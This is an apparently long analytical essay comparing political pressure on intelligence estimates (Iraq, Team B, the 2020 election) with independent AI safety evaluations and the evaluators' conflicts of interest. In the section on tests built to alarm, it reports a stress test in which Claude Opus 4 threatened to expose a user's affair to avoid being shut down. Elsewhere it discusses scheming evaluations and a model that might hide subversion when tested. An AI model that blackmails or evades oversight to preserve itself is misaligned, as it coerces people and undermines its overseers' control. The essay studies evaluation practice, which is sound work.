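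The estimate of Iraq's chemical stockpile shows why it is hard to prove that pressure changed a finding. Analysts had put the stockpile at 10 to 100 metric tons, then raised that to 100 to 500 in 2002. The timing fits political pressure, but Patricia Wald, a former judge who served on the WMD Commission, gives a more innocent explanation in *Analysts and Policymakers* (2006). She writes that analysts relied partly on aerial images that seemed to show growing activity at suspected sites. Some of the growth probably appeared only because the agencies were photographing the sites more often. If official interest in Iraq prompted the extra photographs, it could have raised the estimate without anyone asking for a higher number.

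To apply this test to AI, researchers would need dated internal judgments of a model's risks and the dates when the company promised a launch or made claims to investors. Outsiders have only a few public statements, such as Anthropic's changing statements between August and November 2026 about whether it had met its threshold for research acceleration. Developers could deposit sealed monthly risk estimates with an outside body, which would open them a year later. Researchers would still have to allow for ordinary reasons for growing confidence, since testing tends to finish shortly before a launch. They would also have to check whether a rise in reported incidents came from better monitoring, just as the apparent activity in Iraq came partly from more photographs.

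### Comparing analysts with different consumers

Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University, made the best-known argument against blaming pressure. In *Reports, Politics, and Intelligence Failures* (2006), he pointed out that foreign intelligence services also believed Iraq had banned weapons, even though their analysts had no reason to please the White House and some of their governments opposed the war. He also noted that American analysts resisted the claim of an alliance between Iraq and al-Qaeda, where pressure was heaviest, but were wrong about weapons, where almost everyone already agreed. Jervis accepted that the political atmosphere had probably encouraged too much certainty.

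But the foreign services did not reach their views independently. The WMD Commission blames some of their agreement on extensive sharing of reports and even analysis, often without details of the sources. The most damaging source was Curveball, an Iraqi engineer who invented stories about mobile biological laboratories. A foreign service controlled access to him and did not let the CIA interview him until 2004. The British also relied on a foreign service's reports of mobile laboratories and never had direct access to the source. Several services could therefore repeat one man's lies and seem to confirm each other. This weakens Jervis's comparison but does not refute it, because the Curveball error came from abroad, not from Washington.

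Britain is also a poor example of an intelligence service under less pressure, given what happened to its assessments in the summer of 2002. Its earlier assessments are a better comparison. In those, British analysts shared the American belief that Iraq wanted banned weapons but were more open about how thin the evidence was, which suggests that honest error explains the belief better than it explains the certainty. The resistance over al-Qaeda supports Jervis less than it seems to, because analysts can resist pressure when the evidence is clearly against a claim and still give way when it is ambiguous.

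Agencies within the US government can also be compared. Wald notes that the Energy Department and Air Force intelligence dissented on the subjects they knew best. Expertise explains these dissents better than distance from the policy does, since the Air Force belonged to a Pentagon whose leaders wanted the war. The State Department's intelligence bureau was the only agency to dissent on the whole nuclear program. A former office director there told the Senate Intelligence Committee that the bureau felt protected from politics. This fits the theory that pressure mattered, but it is a single case.

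Staff surveys allow another comparison, but it is misleading because they would have missed anyone who had already left. In April 2004, 17% of analysts at the CIA's weapons center said that some managers with strong views made it hard to publish opposing ones, compared with 23% in the agency's analytic branch as a whole. The lower figure is surprising, because the center had been central to the errors on Iraq. But according to the WMD Commission, the center had by then forced out analysts who asked for reassessments.

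A good comparison in AI would give the same evidence to teams with different clients and keep each from seeing the others' conclusions. The closest public example is a pair of judgments about how much AI had sped up Anthropic's progress. Anthropic said the speed-up was "not yet" twofold, and METR later judged that the pace had roughly doubled. But METR's judgment came after Anthropic's and drew on data that Anthropic controlled. Even if the two had agreed, they might have been repeating the same mistake, like the intelligence services that trusted Curveball. METR's three reports on Chinese models, written without the developers' help, could serve as a comparison group if there were more of them and the models were more alike.

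### Comparing drafts with final texts

An episode from the early 1960s comes close to showing what an agency would have said without interference, because the draft, the instruction to change it and the revised text were all on record. A few months after the Cuban missile crisis, CIA analysts drafted a pessimistic estimate on Vietnam. John McCone, the CIA director, returned it and told them to heed the more optimistic views of military and civilian policy officials, and they revised it accordingly. According to Pillar, McCone apologized to the analysts when the situation in Vietnam worsened and promised not to do it again.

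Usually the reasons for a change are less clear. Wald reports that the public version of the Iraq estimate dropped 15 of the 40 caveats in the classified one, many of them because phrases such as "we judge" were removed. Pillar told the Senate Intelligence Committee that he had advised against "we" only for style, because nobody knew whose name would be on the paper. A note he wrote in May 2002 supports his account.

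The committee checked this explanation against a government paper on Iraqi weapons from 1998. That paper used "we" only once but still conveyed doubt, with words like "probably" and "apparently." So the 2002 paper could have followed the style rule and kept the uncertainty. It also added the phrase "potentially against the U.S. Homeland" to a key judgment about biological attacks, which the style rule does not explain. According to the three Democrats, the agencies could not explain the addition either.

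To tell whether pressure changed the findings of an AI evaluation, researchers would need the drafts, the requests for changes and the reason for each edit. METR has published one review that covers a risk report before and after Anthropic revised it, but the developers' own drafts are private. Even a full archive would miss whatever the authors decided not to write in the first place.

### Holding welcome and unwelcome claims to the same standard

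The WMD Commission found that analysts had reversed the burden of proof and were looking for evidence that Iraq did not have banned weapons. When Iraq said its aluminum tubes were for rockets, which was true, analysts treated the statement as a cover story. After the invasion, an analyst who concluded that Curveball was lying was "read the riot act" by his office director and later asked to leave the weapons center.

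The commission described such treatment as bad management. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) called this tortured logic and said senior managers plainly did not want to change an assessment the White House had used so heavily. Both explanations are possible, because officials who have publicly backed a source have personal as well as political reasons to defend him. A double standard is therefore good evidence of bias but seldom shows what caused it.

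One email comes closer to showing that pressure changed the findings. On the day before Colin Powell's speech to the United Nations, a CIA official replied to a colleague's doubts about the main source on mobile laboratories. The official wrote that "this war's going to happen regardless" and that those in power probably did not care whether the source was reliable, but still asked for a sentence or two of warning. The doubts never reached Powell. The three Democrats quoted the email in their dissent. The official was clearly thinking about the policy while deciding how much the doubts mattered.

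Analysts can also apply double standards to suit themselves. The intelligence agencies' ombudsman later reported that Russia analysts and China analysts had used different standards from each other to judge interference in the 2020 election.

To check AI evaluations in this way, researchers would need complete logs of the tests that evaluators ran, repeated or abandoned, with the reason for each decision. No such logs are public. An experiment would be easier. Researchers could send reviewers the same description of a safety test, give half of them a reassuring result and half an alarming one, and count each group's objections. The experiment would work equally well on a developer's managers and on outside evaluators who worry about AI.

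### When each side accuses the other

*Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2011) notes that intelligence officials, as well as policymakers, can politicize intelligence. Pillar thinks intelligence officers slant their work toward their own opinions less often than toward policymakers' preferences, because objectivity is central to their professional identity and they have less power to shape their surroundings. His argument is less reassuring for AI evaluation, a young profession that many people joined because they were already worried about the technology.

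*The Intelligence Community's Politicization*, by Richard Betts, describes how both sides in American politics now accuse each other of corrupting intelligence. In 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, accused former president Barack Obama of directing a false account of Russian interference in the 2016 election. She also released a 46-page congressional critique of the assessment behind that account. Democrats replied that such charges were themselves corrupting intelligence. Betts, a political scientist who has long studied intelligence failures, judges that abuse by the Trump side "far outweighs lapses of political neutrality" by intelligence staff, and he expects the criminal accusations to collapse.

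The administration can dismiss analysts and seek criminal investigations, and analysts have no comparable power over officials. This imbalance supports Betts's judgment, but it does not show that a particular assessment was sound. Betts doubts that either side will accept the other's reading of the evidence, so a careful answer may change few minds.

### Tests built to alarm

AI safety researchers are often accused of exaggerating their findings. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken*, the UK's AI Security Institute found in July 2025 that many tests for scheming relied on anecdotes, lacked control conditions and led researchers to exaggerated conclusions. The institute compared them with 1970s research in which excited scientists overestimated apes' command of sign language. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, said the tests were "effectively designed to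 grab headlines."

Sacks cited a study in which Anthropic researchers gave models access to a fictional user's emails. The emails showed that he planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair. The lead author, Aengus Lynch, told Transformer that the team set out to create a demonstration "as shockingly harmful as possible." Whenever a model found a harmless alternative, such as writing to the chief executive, the researchers changed the scenario to block it.

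In defense, Lynch said the models could still have accepted being replaced. Evan Hubinger, another of the researchers, said the team had made it very clear that this was a stress test and not normal use. That is a fair answer for a study of whether a model could ever behave this way, but such a study does not measure how often a model would do so in ordinary work. If each of 100 scenarios has a 1% chance of producing blackmail, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. Readers therefore need to know how many versions the researchers tried.

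Other researchers objected that the criticism was too broad. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, felt his work had been unfairly grouped with weaker studies, since the institute had praised the control condition in a paper he led. The institute also said it wanted better methods because it took the risk seriously, and that many papers were already good.

Poor methods do not prove a bias toward alarm. Harry Mayne, a researcher at Oxford, and his colleagues reviewed 445 AI evaluations on many subjects and found that papers often defined their concepts badly and claimed more than they had shown. If tests of ordinary abilities have the same faults, the cause may be that researchers are rushing. Evidence of bias would be that researchers accept weaker evidence for frightening results than for reassuring ones, and nobody has published that comparison. The institute's researchers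 now write down their hypotheses before they run a test, which makes it harder to skew a result in either direction.

The blackmail study also came from a developer, so it is a poor example of outsiders exaggerating a company's risks.

### Attacks on evaluators' ties to effective altruism

By September 2026, critics were criticizing individuals at METR for their ties to effective altruism and to AI companies. Curi reported that one of the lead outside investigators of the attack on Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that he joined the board after the investigation ended.

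The two complaints imply opposite errors, since an evaluator too close to OpenAI should be too gentle with it, and one committed to a movement that fears AI should be too harsh. Critics who make both complaints can dismiss any finding METR publishes. The links are still worth disclosing, but to show that they affected METR's findings, critics would have to name a finding and explain whether it was too gentle or too harsh.

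METR's published work does not consistently lean toward alarm. METR was harsher than Anthropic about the pace of AI research, and Anthropic later moved toward METR's view. But METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks were low. A few reports cannot rule out a smaller bias, and METR's staff may have shared assumptions that none of them questioned, as the Iraq analysts did.

### Verdict on the AI case

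It is **plausible** that pressure from a developer has changed a safety finding, but no public case shows this, and most of the records needed to check are private or do not exist. At least one test was built to alarm, as its lead author has said (**documented**), but the team was Anthropic's own and disclosed that it was a stress test. It is also **plausible** that outside evaluators' fears about AI, or their ties to effective altruism, have made a finding too harsh. Critics have shown that these evaluators have a possible motive, but not that it changed any finding.

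## Dissent, analytic standards and competing teams

Pressure is hard to prove afterward, so intelligence agencies have tried to make their analysis harder to distort. They print disagreements, grade finished papers against written standards and occasionally give the same evidence to a rival team. AI evaluators are now building their own versions of these safeguards. Most of the safeguards help keep pressure from changing the answer to a question, but they help much less when the problem is the question being asked.

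### The State Department's objections in 2002

When American intelligence agencies negotiate a national estimate, the main protection against a watered-down text is each agency's right to print its own view next to the majority's. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research used this right more fully than any other agency in the October 2002 estimate on Iraq. It found no compelling case that Iraq had a comprehensive nuclear weapons program, declined to predict when Iraq might build a bomb, and called reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious."

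The bureau could object partly because it answered to the secretary of state, not to the Pentagon or the CIA director, who issued the estimate. Thomas Fingar, who represented the bureau in 2002, argues in The American Interest that this overlap between agencies is a safeguard because at least two groups of analysts with different bosses look at any important issue, so anyone who wanted to hijack the process would have to capture several organizations. On the aluminum tubes, the bureau could also rely on the Energy Department's centrifuge experts. Despite its independence, the bureau shared the other agencies' mistaken belief that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons.

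Its objections had little effect on the decision to go to war. Fingar says that the decision came before the estimate and that virtually no senior policymaker read the document at the time. In July 2003 an administration official told reporters that neither President Bush nor his national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, had read the footnotes. Even a careful reader would have reached them late, because senior officials had heard the main ideas long before any agency challenged them. Fingar says a wrong judgment is very hard to correct once an official has spoken or acted on it.

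The estimate also recorded dissent in a way that hid how much doubt there was. The Energy Department rejected the most important evidence, the tubes, but still agreed for other reasons that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. The State Department's bureau therefore seemed to be alone in dissenting from the overall conclusion, although the Energy Department, which knew the most about centrifuges, shared its view of the tubes. If the estimate had shown each agency's position on each piece of evidence, the nuclear judgment would have looked far less certain.

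The bureau had more success a few months later, when Colin Powell was preparing his speech to the United Nations. Its analysts marked 38 claims in a draft as weak or unsupported, and the speechwriters removed or changed 28 of them. Powell kept the claim about the tubes but told the Security Council that experts disagreed. The analysts worked for Powell and were commenting on an unfinished draft, and they achieved more this way than they had with a formal dissent in a finished document.

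When Fingar took charge of analysis for the director of national intelligence, he required authors to send drafts to experts in other agencies before policymakers saw them, so that disagreements would come out early. A new rule also required public versions of estimates to include the dissents, which the 2002 white paper had not done properly.

### What Directive 203 requires

In the 2004 law that created the post of director of national intelligence, Congress also ordered regular reviews of the quality of analysis. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the director issued in 2007 and revised in 2015, supplies the standards for those reviews. It has nine rules of tradecraft, meaning the methods of sound analysis. Five of them target distortions that appeared in the Iraq case:

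| Analysts must | Distortion this could catch |
|---|---|
| Describe the quality of their sources | Reliance on an informant nobody had checked, such as Curveball |
| Explain the uncertainty in their main judgments | Lost caveats |
| Separate evidence from assumptions | The untested premise that Iraq's weapons programs existed |
| Consider alternatives | Dismissal of the idea that the tubes were for rockets |
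| Explain changes from earlier judgments | A quiet increase, as in the estimate of Iraq's chemical stockpile |

The other four standards cover relevance to the reader, logical argument, accuracy and the use of graphics. The directive also assigns numerical ranges to probability terms, such as 55% to 80% for "likely".

To score compliance, a staff under the director samples finished papers and rates each one on each standard, from poor to excellent. The scores are only useful if different raters would give the same paper similar marks. Alexandru Marcoci and colleagues tested this in 2019 by having 15 people use a rubric based on the directive to grade 64 reports on made-up intelligence problems. Even after training, raters disagreed too much for a single person's score to be reliable. Averages across several raters were much more consistent, and the researchers recommended at least three raters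 for each paper.

### Whether the standards improved analysis

There seems to be no published comparison of how accurate American estimates were before and after the directive, and the official scores are mostly secret. The available evidence is narrower. In an experiment with 924 people, also from 2019, Bonnie Wintle and colleagues found that readers' understanding of the probability words matched the official meaning only 32% of the time. Putting the numbers in brackets after the word raised this to 66%, but offering a link to a table of definitions hardly helped. A sensible standard can therefore fail because of how authors apply it.

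Fingar reports that an annual anonymous survey of about 20,000 analysts typically produced fewer than a dozen reported attempts at political pressure, none of them successful. But analysts cannot report influence they did not notice, and a low total for the whole intelligence community can hide a problem in one office, such as the one Central Command seems to have had in 2015.

The best-known product of the reformed system is the 2007 estimate on Iran's nuclear program, a 120-page document with nearly 1,500 source notes. Fingar is proud of its methods and says later assessments reaffirmed its conclusions. Its opening judgment was that Iran had halted its "nuclear weapons program", but this depended on a footnote that excluded Iran's declared uranium enrichment, which is among the hardest parts of building a bomb. The analysts had followed the standards, and the judgment was probably correct,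 but the narrow definition led many people to think the danger had passed.

None of the nine standards requires anyone to ask whether the analysts worked on the right question. The relevance rule might even reward them for sticking to the question the policymaker asked. In *Tensions in Analyst-Policymaker Relations*, a January 2003 paper for CIA analysts, Davis treats this as normal. He thinks policymakers are entitled to change the question, ask for more work on the assumptions and request follow-up papers, even if they only want support for views they already hold. He advises tightening standards until no fair criticism of the methods remains, which should expose whatever political pressure is left.

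This is good advice for an analyst under attack, but Davis recommends the extra care mainly for controversial subjects, where policymakers complain most. If managers demand more proof only for papers that annoy somebody, unwelcome findings become harder to publish than welcome ones. Davis describes a policymaker who rejected an inconvenient finding because the evidence would not support a murder conviction.

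Leaders can also use the standards against analysts. Curlee points out that the directive binds the people who write assessments but not the directors who suppress them. In her account, the CIA director withdrew 19 finished papers, on subjects such as white-nationalist terrorism and women's reproductive health, claiming without evidence that they were not objective. She wants Congress to require a written reason for any withdrawal and to ensure that the dissents are preserved.

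### Pressure on estimates of Soviet forces

Printed dissents and written standards leave the same agencies in charge of the analysis. In 1976 the US government went further and gave a team of outside critics the agencies' secret evidence on Soviet nuclear forces.

The pressure on these estimates had begun years earlier. In 1969, while the Nixon administration was pressing for a more alarming view of the SS-9 missile, the CIA wrote in its draft estimate that the Soviet Union was unlikely to seek the ability to destroy American nuclear forces in a first strike. An aide to Defense Secretary Melvin Laird told CIA director Richard Helms that the paragraph containing this judgment contradicted Laird's public position, and Helms deleted the paragraph. The State Department's intelligence bureau restored it as a footnote.

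In 1974 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued that American estimates had repeatedly understated how many missiles the Soviet Union would deploy. He was right about much of the 1960s. Critics of détente, the policy of easing tension with Moscow, took up the argument. In August 1975 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of prominent outsiders, asked President Gerald Ford for a competing estimate. CIA director William Colby objected that an improvised group was unlikely to be more thorough than the agencies.

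Ford soon replaced Colby with George H. W. Bush, for wider political reasons, and Bush approved the experiment in May 1976. By then Ford was competing for the Republican nomination against Ronald Reagan, who was attacking détente. Rovner concludes that both the Nixon and Ford administrations politicized intelligence on the Soviet threat. Curlee classes the pressure in both periods as indirect, but that description fits the pressure in 1976 better than Helms's deletion of the paragraph.

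### Team B's members and claims

The organizers set up three outside panels to compete with the agencies' own analysts, who became Team A. One panel studied the accuracy of Soviet missiles, and another studied Soviet defenses against low-flying aircraft. The third, on Soviet strategic objectives, caused most of the controversy and is the panel people usually mean by "Team B".

Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia at Harvard, led the panel. Its members and advisers included Paul Nitze, Paul Wolfowitz and Daniel Graham, who as a colonel had defended the low count of enemy forces in Vietnam. The panel acknowledged in its report that the organizers had deliberately picked people "known to take a more somber view of the Soviet strategic threat" than the agencies did. Nobody set up a panel of experts who took a milder view.

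Team B accused the CIA of counting weapons while neglecting what Soviet leaders and generals wrote about using them. It thought analysts had assumed that the Soviets, like Americans, believed nobody could win a nuclear war. It concluded that the Soviets were seeking superiority and the ability to fight and win such a war. Some of its reasoning was almost impossible to disprove. For example, when it found no sign that the Soviet navy had a working way to detect submarines without sound, it suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one.

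The archives and later estimates allow a rough comparison:

| What the outside panels claimed in 1976 | What later evidence showed |
|---|---|
| The Soviet Union could have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984 | It had about 235 |
| Soviet missiles were more accurate than the CIA believed | In 1985 the CIA lowered its estimate of the accuracy of an important missile, the SS-19 |
| The Soviets might already have a way to find submarines without sound | Some Soviet submarines carried sensors that looked for wakes, but no system that could reliably find American missile submarines came to light |
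| Soviet leaders sought the ability to fight and win a nuclear war | The military did plan to fight one, but former officials described leaders as more deterred than American analysts had thought |

Team B's criticism about Soviet thinking had some merit, because Soviet planners took the practical side of nuclear war more seriously than many Americans assumed. But Raymond Garthoff, a former diplomat and CIA analyst who studied the declassified records, found that almost all of Team B's criticisms were wrong and that its specific corrections always made the threat look larger.

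The official estimates had already begun to err in the direction Team B favored. A 1989 CIA review found that every estimate from 1974 to 1986, including those completed before Team B met, had exaggerated how fast the Soviet Union would modernize its strategic forces. Wohlstetter had identified a real error, but the agencies had stopped making it by the time the advisory board used it to justify a competing team.

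### When a competing team corrects bias

A simple model shows why the selection of team members mattered so much. Suppose experts' opinions on Soviet strength follow a normal distribution centered on the truth. A team drawn from the most alarmed tenth will start, on average, about 1.75 standard deviations too high, before seeing any secret evidence. A reader who averages the two teams' estimates will then be nearly 0.9 standard deviations too high if the official estimate is correct, but exactly right if it is 1.75 standard deviations too low.

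A one-sided team improves the average only if the organizers know which way the official estimate errs, and in that case they hardly need the team. If they instead recruited a team from each end of the range of opinion, the two biases would roughly cancel, and the gap between the teams would show how much of the answer came from prior beliefs.

A biased team can still contribute a good argument that the official analysts have missed, if readers judge the argument rather than just averaging the conclusions. The 1976 exercise made it difficult to judge the arguments this way. At a meeting in November, well-known strategists confronted much younger CIA analysts, and according to participants, the analysts did badly. Accounts of the exercise also reached the newspapers before the end of the year. In 1978 a Senate committee that reviewed the episode criticized the narrow range of views on the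 objectives panel.

Competition had also shifted the question toward what Soviet leaders ultimately wanted. Analysts can later find out whether they counted bombers correctly, but a claim about Soviet intentions was much harder to check, and it suited people who already felt sure of the answer.

### Several AI evaluators on one risk

In its September 2026 letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asked developers to embed several evaluation organizations "across a range of priority risk areas". Spreading evaluators across areas covers more questions, but it may leave only one team on each, with no other team to notice its mistakes. OpenAI's November pilots overlap more, because Apollo Research, METR and Transluce all study aspects of alignment. But the teams have different tasks and see different material, and no public agreement yet assigns two embedded teams the same question.

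A second team helps less if it depends on the same evidence. Suppose each evaluator misses a hazard 30% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, two evaluators will both miss it only 9% of the time. Now suppose that in 20% of cases the developer's records don't contain the telling evidence, so everyone misses the hazard. For each evaluator's overall rate to stay at 30%, they must miss 12.5% of the remaining cases through their own mistakes. The chance that both miss it is now

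0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125² ≈ 21%,

and no number of extra evaluators can bring it below 20%. A second team is a good check on careless analysis, but after that, developers would gain more by giving the teams different evidence than by adding a third team with the same records.

The selection problem from 1976 also applies here. If a developer invites two groups that both expect scheming, or two that both doubt it, their agreement mostly reflects the developer's choice of groups. The comparison would be more informative if the developer paired a group that expects scheming with researchers who have criticized scheming tests, and had both write down in advance which results would change their minds.

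### Publishing disagreements with staff

In its letter, the forum also asks companies to let evaluators report how their conclusions differ from each other's and from those of the company's employees. METR's dispute with Anthropic over the research-acceleration threshold is the best example so far. METR was in a stronger position than the State Department's bureau, which could not publish its objections.

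The 2002 case suggests that evaluators should state their disagreement before the company launches a model or reassures its investors, because afterward they have to overturn a judgment that people have already acted on. They should also record who disagrees about which piece of evidence. Several members of a developer's staff might accept the conclusion that a model is safe while each doubts a different test behind it, and a count of those who reject the conclusion would miss these doubts.

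Published disagreement about a finding gives readers a better answer, but it rarely changes which questions evaluators examine, because people can disagree about a finding only after someone has looked for one.

### The AEF-1 standard

The closest AI equivalent of Directive 203 is AEF-1, a standard and checklist for independent evaluations. The AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce founded and chairs, published it on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. METR used AEF-1 for its *Frontier Risk Report*, and Transluce will use it to document its working conditions at OpenAI. A common format should make it easier to compare the terms different developers offer.

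The standard bars a developer from controlling the organization that evaluates it, but Bak-Coleman observes that this clause would not stop one developer from controlling an organization that evaluates its competitor. The evaluator would only have to disclose the competitor's ownership stake. Two American heart associations treat ties to a competing manufacturer as relevant when they write medical guidelines, and they let a panelist with such a tie join the discussion but not vote. The checklist's question about simultaneous employment also does not cover past consulting. Bak-Coleman cites a researcher who advised OpenAI on persuasion risks and later helped write a Transluce report that evaluated an OpenAI model.

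The forum could close these gaps with a few extra questions. A larger weakness is that evaluators fill in the checklist themselves, whereas a separate staff grades intelligence papers. The experiment on Directive 203 suggests that adding a single outside grader would not be enough.

AEF-1's clauses on control and employment are meant to stop evaluators from slanting their findings, but an evaluator could satisfy all of them while testing only the risks the developer proposed.

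### Fixing the scope and listing what it leaves out

Agreeing on the scope before work starts protects the choice of questions, because the developer then can't drop a topic that becomes awkward. Anthropic dropped METR's planned check on computing power partway through an assessment, and a firm agreement might have kept it in.

But a fixed scope can also restrict the evaluator too much. Alex Meinke, Apollo Research's head of research, complained that OpenAI treated Apollo's assignment as covering "one part of one model's training," EconoTimes reports. An evaluator needs the right to add questions, and the developer should need the evaluator's consent to remove them. GovAI recommends continuous assessments with detailed reports at least every quarter, which would give evaluators regular chances to add what the last agreement left out.

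Someone also has to check whether the original scope was sensible. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of assessments could miss the most consequential ways AI causes harm. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that regulators make developers state and defend the assumptions behind their evaluations, including that they have thought of all the important ways their model could do harm and that the test tasks are good substitutes for the real danger.

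This proposal addresses the choice of questions directly. If American analysts had been required to defend the assumption that Iraq's weapons programs existed before they collected more details about them, they might have noticed how old most of their evidence was. However, a developer can defend an assumption badly, and a regulator with less expertise may not notice.

Publishing a list of the questions an evaluation did not examine, as Apollo plans to do after its OpenAI pilot, is cheaper and needs no regulator. The list keeps readers from assuming there is no problem just because the evaluation doesn't mention one.

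A list contains only the questions somebody thought of, and people can ignore it, as the intelligence agencies largely did with their own list of gaps in their knowledge of Iraq's weapons. Developers should therefore have to give either a date for examining each item or a reason for leaving it out. Evaluators could help by ranking the items by how much the answer might change their conclusion.

### Testing a developer's stated claims

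The Frontier Model Forum's report on how its members use outside assessments describes them as a way to "confirm evaluations or claims" about safety. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a tougher version, in which evaluators try to verify or falsify the developer's safety claims and publicly report the results. A developer that has to state a claim precisely enough for others to refute it has less room to adjust the categories later.

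This approach can also let the evaluator choose the questions. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) listed four claims that a developer must be able to make about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the methods that align and control it. Six weeks later, OpenAI asked Apollo to assess four very similar claims. Apollo had in effect written its own questions, though all of them concern the risk it specializes in.

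OpenAI's wording is weaker than Apollo's in two places. Apollo had asked for tests strong enough to suggest that a model has no propensity for subversion. OpenAI set the claim, as Mowshowitz quotes it, that strong tests "do not elicit subversion", which could be true of a dangerous model that recognizes when it is being tested. Apollo had also written that subversive reasoning "would be detected", which OpenAI changed to "would be detectable", and reasoning can be detectable even if nobody is monitoring it. The softer wording also appears in Apollo Research's announcement of the pilot, so OpenAI may not have insisted on it, but a careful report should state which version the evidence supports.

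The claims are also likely to be much broader than the evidence. The claim that training did not reward subversion seems to cover all of OpenAI's training, but if Meinke is right, Apollo can examine only part of one model's training.

A claim that something never happened is even harder to verify, because evaluators can refute it with one example but cannot prove it from a sample. Suppose a company has 10 million transcripts of internal use, and evaluators read a random 30,000 without finding any subversion. With 95% confidence, they can conclude only that the rate is below about 1 in 10,000. As many as 1,000 of the company's transcripts could still contain subversion, even if the evaluators never overlook a case. The company should instead claim that the rate is below a stated number, which evaluators can test.

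Claim-based assessment will still miss any danger the developer has made no claim about. A developer that writes its own list of claims can choose ones it expects to pass, so outsiders should be able to add to the list. If the developer declined to make one of the added claims, the evaluators could publish the refusal with their results.

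## Independent appointment, funding and appeal

Printed dissents and written standards protect an assessment only while the assessors keep their jobs and their access. A stronger safeguard is to take the power to choose, pay or dismiss assessors away from anyone who wants a particular answer. Intelligence agencies have done little of this, while pollution and banking regulators have done more, with mixed results.

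### What the intelligence ombudsman found in 2021

American intelligence analysts who think their work is being distorted can complain to an ombudsman. A 2004 law created one in the office of the director of national intelligence, who appoints the ombudsman. The CIA has its own. By statute, the CIA director chooses this ombudsman from current or former senior officers, and the ombudsman surveys the staff every year (FindLaw). The law also requires quarterly reports to the congressional intelligence committees (Civic Source, *Section 3525*).

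On 29 October 2020, five days before the presidential election, Senate overseers asked the national intelligence ombudsman, Barry Zulauf, to investigate whether intelligence on foreign interference had been politicized. In his report for the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2021), he found pressure "from above and below."

The worst case of pressure from above was the talking points that accompanied an official's statement in March 2020. Analysts thought they misdescribed the agencies' views, and Zulauf could find nobody who admitted writing them. In May, the acting director, Richard Grenell, delayed a memorandum for weeks, and Zulauf judged that some of the editing looked politically motivated. Analysts also said that their managers had weakened an August assessment by playing up China and making the Russian threat sound "not too controversial." John Ratcliffe, by then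 the director, insisted on including material about China although he knew the analysts disagreed.

The pressure from below was in the opposite direction. China analysts seemed reluctant to present work that might support the administration's policies. When two national intelligence officers wrote a memorandum offering an alternative view of China's activities, CIA managers pressed colleagues to withdraw their support for it. Some of those colleagues were on loan from the CIA and would eventually have to return.

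Zulauf also had the staff who grade papers against Directive 203 review that year's election products, and they found no politicization. Graders see the finished paper, but the pressure showed in the delays, the edits and the messages between managers.

### What the inquiry achieved

In *Safeguarding Objectivity in Intelligence Analysis*, Zulauf (2021) recalls that the analysts first asked their own managers for help, and almost none got it. Ombudsmen from three agencies then brought him the complaints, which he traced to the leaders of the office he worked for. He had a signed resignation letter in his pocket when he told Ratcliffe that Ratcliffe and other leaders had broken the law. Ratcliffe sent the report to Congress unchanged.

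Ratcliffe deserves credit for that, but he had only two weeks left in the job and little to gain from firing the ombudsman. The report also came two months after the election, too late to help voters. The next director accepted the findings, and most of the remedies Zulauf lists are training courses, seminars and messages to staff.

Each political side could use parts of the report. The Washington Examiner's *Intelligence analysts downplayed Chinese election influence to avoid supporting Trump policies* led with the findings against analysts. The Washington Times (2021) presented the report alongside Ratcliffe's own complaint that analysts with an alternative view of China faced undue pressure. Zulauf had documented both that pressure and Ratcliffe's part in the affair. He had no authority over Grenell or the aides who had left with him and did not interview them, which left a gap in his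 inquiry.

The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found related faults in the handling of a different 2020 report on Russian interference. According to ClearanceJobs, the department had not followed its own procedures when it edited and distributed that report. The two inquiries are good evidence that watchdogs inside government can establish afterwards what went wrong, but neither stopped it at the time.

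### Why the safeguards failed in 2025

The director of national intelligence, who dismissed the two leaders of the National Intelligence Council over the Tren de Aragua assessment, also appoints the ombudsman. The ombudsman can investigate and advise, but cannot block or reverse a dismissal. Curlee calls the office "a complaint box held by the perpetrator." Officers who lose their security clearance, and with it their livelihood, can appeal to a panel, but the head of the agency can ignore its advice.

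Congress has more power, but it seldom acts quickly. Usually only the majority party can issue a subpoena, and in 2025 the president's party controlled both chambers. The Iraq inquiries were slow for similar reasons. The Senate Intelligence Committee did not publish its comparison of officials' public statements with the intelligence until June 2008, five years after the invasion and after control of the Senate had changed.

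A panel of outsiders can also serve the interests of the person who uses the intelligence. The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem* explains that the CIA withdrew 19 papers after the President's Intelligence Advisory Board reviewed hundreds. The same board, under an earlier name, had asked for the competing estimate that led to Team B. Because the president appoints its members from outside the agencies, they are independent of the analysts but not of the president, who is the analysts' most powerful reader.

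Curlee wants Congress to give the ombudsman the protections of an inspector general, including advance written notice of any removal, and direct access to the oversight committees. The director would have to notify Congress in writing before or after removing the council's chair or a national intelligence officer, and the ombudsman would review the decision. The appeal panel's findings on clearances would become binding, and agencies could no longer revoke former officials' clearances in bulk. Any intelligence document released to the public would have to carry a date and the name of the office that produced it.

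Most of these reforms would slow retaliation and make it more visible but would not prevent it. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A federal judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone, partly because the president could give notice and dismiss them again. Curlee concedes that perhaps no reform could restrain an administration willing to bend the law. The binding panel is probably her strongest proposal, because it would take a decision away from the agency head.

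### The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on changing who controls an assessor comes from factories in Gujarat, India. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential had been required to hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions.

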